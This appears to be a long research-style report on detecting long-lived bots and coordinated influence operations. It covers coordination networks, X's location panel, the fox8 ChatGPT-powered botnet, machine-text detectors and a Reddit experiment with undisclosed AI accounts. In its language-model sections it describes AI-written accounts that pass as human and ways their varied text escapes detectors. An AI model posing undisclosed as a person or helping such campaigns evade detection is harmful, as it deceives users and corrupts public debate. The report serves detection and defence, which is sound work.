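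Torres-Lugo and colleagues found that, among accounts whose totals fell, this method gave an average of 94 deletions a day, when the true average was 171. It would miss most fake-trend activity because the bots post and delete within minutes.

The Internet Archive's collection can include some of those posts, because it recorded tweets as they appeared and also stored deletion notices. Each trend bot typically posted once per attack, and the collection holds about 1% of tweets. A bot that joined ten attacks had about a 10% chance of appearing at least once, and one that joined 100 had about 63%. The collection is much better at revealing an attack than at identifying every account in it, since it would contain only about four posts from an attack with 400.

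Archived profiles can also show an account's former names, descriptions and follower counts. They are least useful for dormant accounts, which may never have been archived because they neither post nor get retweeted. The archive Elmas used also ends in 2022. Old profiles can expose someone who once used a real name and has since become anonymous. Elmas and colleagues limited this privacy risk by studying only popular accounts and those Twitter had already linked to state operations.

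### Checks a reviewer can make

Each of these signs has an ordinary explanation.

| Check | Suspicious sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Name changes | name, username and description all change at once, with no mention of the old identity | marriage, a rebranded business, a new pseudonym, or a fan who often changes names |
| Gaps | years of silence, then heavy posting | someone returned after a long break, perhaps for an election |
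| Language or topic | a sudden and lasting switch | a move abroad, a new job or a new interest |
| Follower history | the account gained its followers under a different identity | a hobby page changed subject, or a business changed hands openly |
| Deletion counts | frequent bulk removal of recent posts | corrected mistakes, or a tool that deletes posts automatically, which some journalists use to reduce risk |

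Reviewers need a baseline for deletions. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) cites an average of 7 to 11 deleted tweets a week for ordinary users. In *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter* (2020), accounts that organised mass mutual following deleted at least 420 tweets a day on average. A count that high needs explaining, but if the reviewer has only a few days of data, it could come from a single large clean-up.

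A single sign is usually weak evidence, because genuine users are so much more common. Suppose 1% of username changes are misleading repurposings, and 32% of those involve deleted posts, compared with 5% of innocent changes. Then only about 6% of the username changes that involve deleted posts are misleading. The evidence is stronger when several changes happen together, such as a new name, a new language and the loss of all old posts in the same week.

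Platforms can also see where people log in from, and can act without suspending the account. Thomas and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious user to reconfirm the account's email address, since only 47% of the accounts they bought came with access to that email. A genuine owner may also have lost access to an old address, so failing this check should lead to further review. If somebody has hijacked the account, the platform should return it to its owner, because suspending it would punish the victim.

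### X's account-information display

In November 2025, X began showing some of this history to the public. Clicking an account's join date opens a panel called "About this account". According to NDTV, the panel shows where the account is based, how many times its username has changed and when it last changed, and how the user connects to X. A reviewer would still need an archived profile or another record to learn the earlier names.

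X infers an account's location from the internet addresses it has used. Social Media Today reports that the company admitted to errors at launch. Some locations came from an outdated process, and the country of creation was wrong for some old accounts, especially if their owners had signed up through a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. X soon removed the country of creation, as The Verge reported in *X’s messy About This Account rollout has caused utter chaos*. The removal makes it harder to check whether a long-lived account has been sold, because a difference between its original and current countries could be a sign of sale.

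The current location can also be misleading. Fortune (2025) reported that the panel placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. Axios (2025) reported that several accounts posing as women who supported Donald Trump appeared to be based in Thailand, but noted X's warning that recent travel can affect the location shown.

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's location panel showed half of them in the United States and half abroad. Those shown abroad were more likely to have changed their usernames and posted more scams and more about cryptocurrency, but did not lean further left or right.

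After the launch, these accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have had they followed the other accounts' trend. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% in Asia, with little or no change in Europe. Chuai and colleagues note that accounts in nearby or culturally similar places are more likely to belong to people who really moved. The study did not identify bots, and the accounts X placed abroad were newer on average, so it provides little evidence about long-lived bots.

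By the time the researchers collected their data, X had suspended 3.0% of the accounts it placed abroad and 0.3% of the others. The researchers could not tell whether the panel contributed to this, because X does not provide suspension dates.

The panel can also endanger genuine users. Human Rights Watch warns in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that it may expose journalists and activists who have fled their countries. Users can show a broader region instead of a country, but apparently cannot hide their location altogether. The organisation wants X either to switch the location feature off or to let users opt out.

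## Finding accounts that act together over months

One account's names, gaps in activity and deletions often give a reviewer only weak evidence. Comparing the account with others can give much stronger evidence, because an operator who runs many accounts usually gives them similar tasks. Accounts are coordinated if their actions match more closely than independent users' actions would.

Suppose two accounts each retweet 10 of the 1,000 posts on a subject. Ten retweets is an ordinary number, so neither account looks odd. But if each picked its posts independently and at random, the chance of them sharing five or more would be about 1 in 130 million. A classifier that scores one account at a time doesn't measure this overlap.

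People don't pick posts at random, so real users pick the same posts far more often than chance would predict. Most of the difficulty is in estimating how much overlap to expect between people who don't know each other.

Group methods have already found bots that single-account detectors missed. Two such methods found over 90% of the Rome election bots, and researchers noticed the Syrian botnet because its accounts kept retweeting one another. *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018) uncovered groups of bots that promoted obscure stocks by mentioning them alongside popular ones. A detector classified 71% of the accounts that posted suspicious tweets as bots, but Twitter had suspended only 37% of them a few months later.

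### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that needs no labelled bots:

1. Choose an action that independent users would rarely have in common.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. List what each remaining account did, giving rare actions more weight.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, and link the similar ones.
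5. Remove the weak links and look for clusters among the rest.
6. Inspect the clusters by hand.

They tried it on five kinds of action, all on Twitter.

| Shared action | Minimum activity | Links kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the same username at different times | 10 Botometer look-ups | all | 7,879 linked accounts |
| Posting the same images about the Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | top 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters |
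| Using the same hashtags in the same order on one day | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags that day | all | 1,809 accounts over about three months |
| Retweeting the same posts about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group | 10 retweets | top 0.5% | one cluster for the group and one against it |
| Posting about cryptocurrencies in the same half-hours | 8 tweets | top 0.5% | price-manipulation groups, mixed with other spam |

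For retweets, they weighted each post with a formula called TF-IDF, which reduces the influence of popular posts. The invented example below has 1,024 accounts and uses a simple version of the formula. A post's weight is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024/n, where n is the number of accounts that retweeted it.

| Post | Retweeted by | Weight | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
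| 1 | 512 accounts | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4 accounts | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 16 accounts | 6 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 16 accounts | 6 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | 4 accounts | 8 | no | no | yes |
| 6 | 16 accounts | 6 | no | no | yes |

The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, where a post that an account did not retweet counts as zero:

similarity(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

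Each account's squared weights add up to 1 + 64 + 36 = 101. Accounts A and B share posts 1 and 2, so their similarity is (1 + 64)/101, or 0.64. Accounts A and C share only post 1, so theirs is 1/101, or 0.01. If every post had the same weight, the similarities would be 0.67 and 0.33. The weighting therefore hardly changes the similarity between accounts that share a rare post, but almost eliminates it between accounts that share only a viral one.

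Pacheco and colleagues had nearly a year of data on the White Helmets, so a bot that retweeted once a month would reach the minimum of ten retweets after ten months. A one-month study with the same minimum would have dropped it. Longer collection periods can therefore keep quiet, long-lived bots in the analysis.

A cluster may contain few or no bots. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of their five cases, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts scored as human. Some of these may be well-disguised bots and others may be people. The largest hashtag cluster on one day held 404 accounts that posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president about deaths from gun violence. Software wrote those posts, but the accounts may well have belonged to real supporters of gun control.

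### How much matching chance can explain

Keeping the strongest 0.5% of links does not show that those links are suspicious, because every set of accounts has a strongest 0.5% of links. Pacheco and colleagues therefore checked clusters by hand and suggested a statistical test for future work.

The test would randomly shuffle who retweeted what, while keeping each account's number of retweets and each post's popularity the same. If accounts A and B reach a similarity of 0.64 in only 2 of 1,000 shuffles, chance is a poor explanation for their match. But among a million unrelated pairs, about 2,000 would match this well by chance, so a large study needs a much stricter cutoff.

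Shuffling also treats everyone as equally likely to retweet a given post, so two supporters of the same football club will easily have more retweets in common than it predicts. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) argues that a group is evidence of coordination only if expected patterns of activity and the chance matches they produce cannot explain its total signal. On this view, the shape of a network is not enough evidence, since ordinary habits can also produce a dense cluster.

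The same paper calculates that combining M kinds of action lowers the detection threshold by a factor of √M, which makes weaker coordination detectable. Four kinds would halve the threshold. I expect a smaller gain in practice when the kinds overlap, for example when every post with a certain link also carries the same hashtag.

### Methods based on timing and sequences

Accounts can also match in timing. *Setting the clock* (2026) explains that many methods count two similar actions as a match only if they fall within the same time window. Facebook's SynchroTrap, an early example, groups accounts that often take matching actions at about the same time.

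Pacheco and colleagues compromised on half-hour windows for the cryptocurrency tweets because shorter ones produced too few matches and day-long ones too many false ones. Fixed windows can also separate posts made close together. Posts at 10:29 and 10:31 don't match, even though posts at 10:01 and 10:29 do. Overlapping windows avoid this but take more computing.

DeBot allows for small delays by using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one timeline to fit another as closely as possible. If one account posts at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 and a second posts at 9:02, 10:05 and 11:01, a minute-by-minute comparison finds no match, but warping lines up all three posts. Comparing every pair this way would be slow, so DeBot first uses hashing to pick out accounts whose timelines are likely to be similar.

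RTbust studies how long accounts wait before retweeting. A neural network compresses each account's pattern of delays into a few numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups accounts with nearly the same numbers. Two accounts can match even if they never retweet the same post.

Cresci and others developed "Digital DNA", which turns each account's history into a string of letters, such as T for a tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then finds the longest run that accounts have in common, ignoring exact times. It was one of the two group methods that did well on the Rome election bots.

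Long histories need a higher threshold because longer strings share longer runs by chance. If two accounts choose among three letters at random, their longest common run will be about 10 letters when each has 200 posts and about 15 when each has 3,200. People who only retweet are a harder problem, because their strings consist entirely of R and any two of them match completely.

### Matches that repeat month after month

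A long-lived account gives a group detector more chances to test the same match. Suppose a study covers 10,000 accounts, which form about 50 million pairs, and an unrelated pair passes the similarity threshold by chance in 5% of months. About 2.5 million unrelated pairs will pass in any one month. If the months are independent, the chance that a pair passes in at least five of six is

6 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95 + 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.0000018

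so only about 90 unrelated pairs will do so.

A botnet of 50 accounts would add 1,225 pairs. If each pair passes in 90% of months, about 1,100 of them pass in a given month, but they are hard to pick out from 2.5 million false matches. Over six months, about 1,085 of the botnet's pairs pass at least five times, and they make up 92% of all the pairs that do.

This is too hopeful, because chance matches are not independent from month to month. People who share an interest this month will probably share it next month. Suppose the 10,000 accounts include 1,000 fans of one band, and each pair of fans passes in half of all months.

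| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Pass in one month | Pass in at least five of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated accounts | about 50 million | about 2.5 million | about 90 |
| Botnet of 50 | 1,225 | about 1,100 | about 1,085 |
| 1,000 fans | 499,500 | about 250,000 | about 54,600 |

With the fans included, the botnet's share of the persistent pairs drops from 92% to about 2%.

Comparing each pair of fans with other fan pairs gives a better baseline. If the threshold is set so that only 5% of fan pairs pass it in a month, about one pair in the whole group would pass in five of six months by chance. But some people match for lasting reasons that no baseline for fans would account for. Colleagues may share everything their employer posts, and activists may work from a common list of hashtags. With the higher threshold, bots whose operator makes them act like fans could also go undetected.

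Repeated matching is also slow. A five-month test can't yet detect a campaign that started last week, and it will never detect a bot that the platform suspends after three months. The method is therefore better at detecting long-lived accounts than short-lived ones, which is the opposite of many single-account features.

### Ordinary communities match too

Studies of elections show that detectors find coordination among ordinary partisans. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) measured how strongly accounts were linked instead of sorting them into coordinated and uncoordinated. The large Labour and Conservative communities each had a small, tightly linked core among many loosely linked users. One of the most tightly linked groups was a small campaign against a tax, so a high coordination score is not a sign of fake accounts.

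*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that activists can be coordinated and authentic, while someone who runs a single fake account is inauthentic but uncoordinated. The paper also says that methods have been good at finding coordination but have had limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones.

In *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues (2023) followed coordinated communities through the month before the 2019 UK election and the 2020 US election. They studied the 1% of users who retweeted most, and linked those who retweeted the same posts. They built a network for each seven-day period, starting each period one day after the last.

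About 600 communities appeared at some point in the UK data and about 2,000 in the US data, but only a few lasted all month. Those few contained most of the users. Even they changed a good deal:

- One pro-Labour community almost doubled in size in five days.
- A community of Hong Kong protesters who supported Donald Trump lost more than half its members in the last two weeks before the election.
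- About half the members of the main UK communities stayed in the same one all month, compared with about 18% in most of the main US communities.

A group could keep a steady size while its membership changed. In a British group that promoted tactical voting, many people joined and left each week, though often the same people came back.

Because of these changes, a detector can lose a persistent group if it requires the same cluster to appear every month. Counting how often each pair of accounts matches, and allowing a missed month or two, works better for accounts that leave and return. But the data covered only one month per election, so they do not show how such groups change over half a year. Most of these users were also probably genuine, and an operator may keep a botnet's membership steadier.

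Merging all the months into one large network causes a different error. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) describes accounts A and B coordinating in one period, and B and C coordinating much later for an unrelated reason. A merged network puts all three in one community, although A and C may have nothing to do with each other. This error is especially likely with long-lived accounts, because they have more time to form unrelated links. If somebody sold account B between the two periods, A and C might have different operators.

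### How much of a known operation these methods recover

Tardelli and colleagues also tested their method on an operation that Twitter had linked to the government of Honduras, using a month of tweets from its accounts and from genuine ones. They measured performance by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. Most settings scored between 75% and 91%, and a single network for the whole month scored 82%. Tracking changes over time therefore helped only with well-chosen settings. They found the best settings, a three-day window moved forward two days at a time, by using the accounts' labels, which nobody would have for a newly discovered operation.

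*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, comparing 20 methods and variants on 26 labelled datasets of information operations, including several linked to Iran, Russia and China.

Their own method avoids fixed time windows. For each hashtag, retweeted post, mentioned user or link that two accounts share, it adds up

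e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

where Δt is the time between the two accounts' actions, n is the number of accounts that took the action, and β sets how quickly the value of a match fades. Suppose 11 accounts use a hashtag and β is 0.1 per minute. Two of them using it five minutes apart adds 0.061 to their link, and using it an hour apart adds only 0.0002. Twenty matches at five minutes add about 1.2, so repetition over a long period builds a strong link.

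The method keeps the four kinds of action in separate layers and then looks for clusters across all of them. The table compares this combined version with the hashtag layer alone on six operations, counting only the cluster that best fits each operation.

| Operation | Combined: precision | Combined: recall | Hashtags only: precision | Hashtags only: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 100% | 55% | 45% | 61% |
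| Cuba | 98% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| China 1 | 98% | 6% | 62% | 58% |
| Iran 1 | 100% | 3% | 49% | 29% |
| Iran 4 | 100% | 1% | 97% | 63% |
| Iran 5 | 96% | 21% | 100% | 77% |

The combined method's best clusters are nearly pure but often contain only a small part of the operation. Much of the rest was probably in other clusters. Iannucci and colleagues also averaged the purity of all clusters with at least two accounts, giving more weight to those with more members of the operation. For Iran 1, the average was 100%. An analyst who found one cluster would therefore have a reliable lead but would still need to connect it to the others.

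Searching by hashtags alone found most of two Iranian operations but none of the Cuban one. The main argument for combining several types of action is that an investigator does not know in advance which one will reveal a new operation. The combined method ranked first of the 20 methods by average purity, but second across all six measures, behind a simpler method that looks for accounts mentioning the same users within five minutes.

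The hashtag-sequence method from Pacheco and colleagues ranked second to last across all measures. That ranking may be partly unfair, because all of the method's clusters were scored as one large group, while several other methods were scored by their best cluster.

Operators don't always keep all their accounts active at once. In one of the simulations by Iannucci and colleagues, six coordinated accounts took turns being active. The method split them into two clusters when it used one kind of action, but grouped all six together when a second kind was added. The simulation covered only seven days and 46 accounts, so it is weak evidence about an operation that rotates thousands of accounts over a year.

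The results from real operations may also be too favourable. The test included only operations that had already been discovered, perhaps partly because their accounts matched so closely. The method also clusters genuine users, even when they barely coordinate, so people still have to decide which clusters matter. Neither Tardelli and colleagues nor Iannucci and colleagues report recall by account age, so their results support looking at groups but don't show whether long-lived members are easier or harder to detect than new ones.

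### Operations on more than one platform

An operation can look small on each platform it uses and still be large overall. Retweets cannot connect its accounts across platforms, because an account on one platform cannot retweet a post on another. A detector has to use things that can appear on more than one platform, such as links, images, phrases or usernames. Iannucci and colleagues expect their method to work wherever a platform records the time of each interaction, but they did not test it across several platforms at once.

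Investigators have linked some accounts across platforms. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied platform takedowns until it closed. The group found dozens of accounts still active on X that belonged to networks Meta had identified, including 81 linked to China. It also examined Iranian and Chinese networks that had targeted the 2022 US midterms on Twitter, and found a few of the Iranian accounts promoting left-wing candidates on Reddit.

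The 81 accounts remained on X after another company had exposed the networks behind them, so they may have lasted more because the companies shared little with each other than because the accounts were well disguised. DiResta helped run the work and argues for its return, but this point does not depend on her involvement or her argument.

### Campaigns that outlive their accounts

Repeated matching works only if the same accounts are still there the next month, and many persistent operations don't keep the same accounts that long. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) notes that some state campaigns have lasted for years or even decades, while other coordinated activity uses disposable accounts for short bursts.

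An operation can run for years using short-lived accounts. Secondary Infektion, a campaign linked to Russia, ran from 2014 to 2020 and typically abandoned an account after a single post. Doppelganger, another campaign linked to Russia, has been active since 2022. It imitates the websites of well-known newspapers and spreads links to the imitations through large numbers of short-lived accounts.

If 50 accounts promote a fake news site in January and 50 new ones replace them in February, no pair of accounts can match in both months. The six-month test would miss the campaign even though it never stopped. The site's address stays the same, and the images, the wording or the way the operator fills in profiles may too. Investigators can group accounts by these features instead, then check whether the same material keeps appearing on new accounts.

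Pacheco and colleagues found a persona that lasted while the accounts using it changed. In June 2015, news reports identified the username @GullyMN49 as the source of an offensive tweet about Barack Obama. In March 2017, 23 different accounts used the name within five days. The researchers suspect that the operators were trying to keep the persona in use after users had reported it. Twitter later banned the username, but 21 of the 23 accounts were still active when the researchers wrote their paper.

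Grouping accounts by shared material has a version of the A, B and C problem. Sharing a link to a fake newspaper is strong evidence of coordination, since few people would find the site independently. Sharing a popular cartoon is much weaker evidence, because unrelated users may copy it months apart. Campaigns with machine-written posts can easily vary the wording to defeat simple text matching, but their accounts may still share links or hashtags.

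As with the Turkish trend attacks, the length of such a campaign is no evidence that its individual accounts were hard to detect.

### X's claim about 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted against AI data centres in the United States, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Those accounts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the power grid. X acknowledged these were subjects of legitimate debate.

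TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no further details about the operators, their ties to China, how many people the posts reached, or what the other 199,000-plus accounts were doing. X also did not name any accounts, so outsiders could not repeat its analysis.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, checked a small part of the claim. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he searched for an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

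This supports X's claim that such accounts existed and suggests that they had little influence. It doesn't confirm that 200,000 accounts belonged together or that anyone in China ran them. A search for one hashtag would also miss accounts that attacked data centres without using it.

The accounts Linvill found are a poor example of long-lived bots because X had removed them after a few posts, months before it announced the operation. Their early removal may also explain why outsiders had not noticed them. In June, Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) had quoted Linvill as saying that the Clemson team had not found much evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort against data centres.

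The wider campaign may have lasted longer. In June, OpenAI reported that users linked to a Chinese government contractor had used ChatGPT to produce similar material, which gained little attention, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). DiResta thinks OpenAI and X may have found parts of the same network. If so, the campaign would be another persistent operation running at least partly on short-lived accounts, but X has not published the data needed to test this.

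Platforms have evidence that outsiders lack, such as IP addresses, login patterns and details of users' devices. This evidence can show that one operator runs many accounts even if their posts have nothing in common. As DiResta points out, it does not always establish who the operator is or whether a government gave the orders.

Twitter used to let researchers examine the rest. In October 2022 it gave them the posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the midterms. The researchers found that 84% of the tweets (592,333 of 705,864) had no likes. With a similar release from X, outsiders could build a coordination network from the 200,000 accounts, look for separate groups among them, and measure how long each account had lasted before X suspended it.

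## Detecting long-running accounts written by language models

Many of the bots described so far copied text or filled in templates. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write a new post every time. This makes a bot harder to recognise from its text, especially from a single post, but many of the other signs remain.

### Which signals weaken and which remain

Repetition is the sign of automation that language models weaken most. If a model words 1,000 advertisements for the same product differently, a detector that looks for near-copies or a shared template will find few matches. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues found in *Lost in Transformation* that simple measures of similarity no longer detect campaigns whose posts would once have looked broadly alike. Replies have also become less useful for detection, because a model can respond to what the other person wrote, whereas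 scripted bots had to use stock phrases.

Signals that depend less on wording should hold up better:

- **Timing.** A model that writes the posts doesn't change when the software publishes them.
- **Shared targets.** Accounts in a campaign still have to promote the same sites, people or hashtags.
- **Shared infrastructure.** Accounts may still use the same devices or internet addresses, which the platform can see.
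- **Persona.** An account that runs for years makes many claims about its age, job and home, and these can contradict one another or the platform's own data, such as the location that X displays.
- **Generation errors.** A bot sometimes publishes a model's refusal or a request for more information.

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* argues that operators can't easily hide such coordination, because every campaign has to coordinate its messages and because paid staff rarely bother to give each account a distinct personality. The first reason still holds, but the second is weaker now that a language model can create those personalities with little effort.

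One pro-Ukraine campaign on X showed several of these signs at once. ISD, which researches disinformation, noticed the campaign because an account posted a message about OpenAI's policy on targeted harassment. ISD then found 64 more accounts through their posting patterns and shared vocabulary, topics and hashtags. The campaign attacked associates of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, though a few of its tweets were presented as support for him.

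### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes the best-documented early case, in which an error also exposed the bots. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets posted by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, not to bots.

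Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts in their data that linked to any of the three and named the group the fox8 botnet.

Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, but they had posted only about 150 tweets each on average. Many had probably gone unused for years, although their operator could also have deleted old posts. The three websites they promoted were registered in February 2023, so the accounts had been promoting them for less than 11 weeks when the search ended. There is no evidence that the same operator had run the accounts for seven years.

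The bots mixed original tweets, replies and retweets, and some posted selfies taken from other people's profiles. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three sites. Botometer detected almost none of the bots at a threshold of 2.5 out of 5. Yang and Menczer point out that its training predates ChatGPT. But the bots' age and mix of activities may have helped them evade detection as much as their text did, and the test can't separate these explanations.

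The bots were much easier to spot as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation. A pair of bots was also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair of other accounts that had posted the ChatGPT phrase.

### Text detectors on the same accounts

Yang and Menczer then tried two programs for detecting machine-written text. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to tweets with text identifying them as the output of an AI model. OpenAI's classifier also failed when the researchers joined each account's tweets into one long text. It did better on single tweets, so they scored each tweet separately and averaged the results for each account.

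The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the human accounts 48.6. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 84%. The human averages varied much more, with a standard deviation of 9.7 compared with 2.6 for the bots. If both sets of averages follow a bell curve, the threshold catches about 97% of the bots but also wrongly flags about a third of the human accounts.

A test on 1,986 random accounts gave a similar result, with the method flagging 815 of them (41%). Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false positives had posted just one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60.

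### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI withdrew its classifier because it was unreliable, but detectors have since become very accurate on long texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on documents averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the documents written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents.

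Social media posts are much shorter. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how detection varies with length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the best of their three detectors, Binoculars, caught 59% of 200-token machine-written passages but only 10.5% of 10-token ones. Binoculars is older than the models that Desai and colleagues tested, so length explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

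A threshold chosen for long texts can also misclassify many short ones. When Janga and Zhan set Binoculars' threshold on 200-token passages, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. A short passage has fewer words to average over, so its score varies more by chance and crosses the threshold more often.

Training on realistic social media posts helps classifiers detect machine-written ones. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on real Reddit and Telegram messages paired with machine-written imitations, in 17 languages. Their best classifier had an AUC of 97% on new messages of the same kind. On single tweets from the fox8 data, which none of the classifiers had trained on, the highest AUC was only 72%.

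Averaging the individually weak message scores for each account raised the AUC on the fox8 data to as much as 99%, and to about 97% with just 20 messages per account. This is encouraging for detecting long-lived bots because they leave many posts to score.

But the fox8 bots are an easy test. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the bots had revealed themselves and that models write better now. The human tweets also date from years before ChatGPT, and many of the bots wrote about cryptocurrency, so differences in date and topic may have helped the classifiers.

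*TRACE-Bot* combines the text scores with profile data and the regularity of each account's activity. To measure regularity, it records the account's sequence of original posts, retweets and replies, then checks how much a file-compression program shrinks it. A regular sequence shrinks more than a varied one. The detector was 98.5% accurate on the fox8 accounts, but it had trained on other accounts from the same collection, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would detect a different botnet.

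### How weak scores add up

Suppose a detector flags 20% of a bot's posts and 5% of a typical person's. A single flag is weak evidence, and the detector misses four out of five of the bot's posts. But over 100 posts, the bot will collect about 20 flags and the person about five. If the rule is to flag an account when at least 12% of its posts are flagged, the results are:

| | One post | 100 posts | 1,000 posts |
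|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 20% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Typical person | 5% | 0.4% | nearly 0% |
| Person with an unusual style | 15% | 84% | over 99% |

The first two rows assume that the detector's mistakes on different posts are independent, so they tend to cancel out. In the third row, the person's style resembles machine writing, so the detector keeps making the same mistake. Each additional post gives more evidence of that style, but not that a machine wrote the posts.

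If 100 out of 10,000 people write like this, the rule will wrongly flag about 84 of them and about 42 of the other 9,900 after 100 posts. After 1,000 posts, it will wrongly flag nearly all 100 and almost nobody else, even though its overall false positive rate will be only about 1%.

More generally, suppose r is the correlation between the scores of any two posts by the same person, measured across many people. Then n posts reduce the random error in the average only as much as this number of independent posts would:

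n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between posts is 0.1, 100 posts provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and 1,000 provide just under ten, so extending the history beyond 100 posts adds almost nothing.

Some evidence suggests that errors cluster in this way. One of Janga and Zhan's detectors wrongly flagged 13.2% of 50-token passages from Wikipedia but 0.8% of those from news articles, at the same threshold. Such a detector might therefore repeatedly flag a person who writes like an encyclopedia. The wide spread of human averages in the fox8 study also fits this explanation, though accounts with few tweets would also widen the spread.

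*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The difference is small, and some flagged posts may have been machine-written. These per-post rates also don't show whether the errors were spread evenly across people or concentrated on a few.

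Many long-lived accounts have posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which can help show whether a high detector score comes from AI use or the owner's style. If the old posts score as high as the new ones, the owner's style is the more likely explanation. A sharp rise in scores would be more suspicious, but it could also mean that the owner had started using AI to polish or translate posts. The comparison is impossible if the old posts have been deleted, and misleading if the account has changed hands.

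### Looking for campaigns in a stream of posts

A detector can also combine scores from different accounts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) looked for "micro-campaigns", small bursts of coordinated machine-written messages. Grimme generated messages with GPT and placed them in streams of real posts, so the correct label for each generated message was known.

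The study first compared several detectors on individual messages. The strongest used RoBERTa, a language model that researchers can train to classify text. Grimme then combined its scores by user, by period and by topic. This revealed clear patterns in the simulated campaigns.

Suppose a detector flags 60% of machine-written posts and 10% of human ones, and people publish 1,000 posts a day on a topic. The table uses these invented figures to compare two campaigns of 100 machine-written posts and show why the choice matters.

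| Campaign | Scores combined by account | Scores combined by day |
|---|---|---|
| One account posts once a day for 100 days | 60 of its 100 posts flagged, where a person would have about 10 | about half an extra flag a day, too few to notice |
| 100 accounts post once each on the same day | one post per account, too few to judge | 160 of 1,100 posts flagged, where about 110 would be normal |

The excess of 50 flags in the second campaign is about five times the usual random variation, so an analyst would have good reason to look at that day's posts, but it wouldn't show which of the 160 flagged posts came from the campaign. Combining classifier results by account suits a long-lived bot, while combining them by day and topic suits a burst from many accounts, including new ones. *Lost in Transformation* had similarly concluded that even unreliable classifiers can reveal a campaign if enough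 artificial content appears at once.

Grimme also applied the method to real posts about the 2024 US presidential election. The amount of content identified as AI-generated increased, and the activity showed signs of coordination across users, periods and emerging topics.

These findings are harder to interpret than the simulated ones because nobody can be sure who or what wrote the real posts. More people were using AI to help them write in 2024, so some of the increase may have come from ordinary users. A change in the topics or length of posts could also have raised the number of false positives. I think the method is better suited to choosing what to investigate than to estimating how much of the election debate came from bots.

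*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) studied the same election, but first identified coordinated accounts and then checked their posts for AI-generated text. Its text detector was set to avoid false positives, even though this meant missing more machine-written posts, and had a precision between 87% and 97% on test data. Starting with coordination makes researchers less likely to mistake one person's unusual style for a campaign.

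### AI accounts that argued on Reddit for four months

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers contacted them after it had ended. Reddit then banned the accounts.

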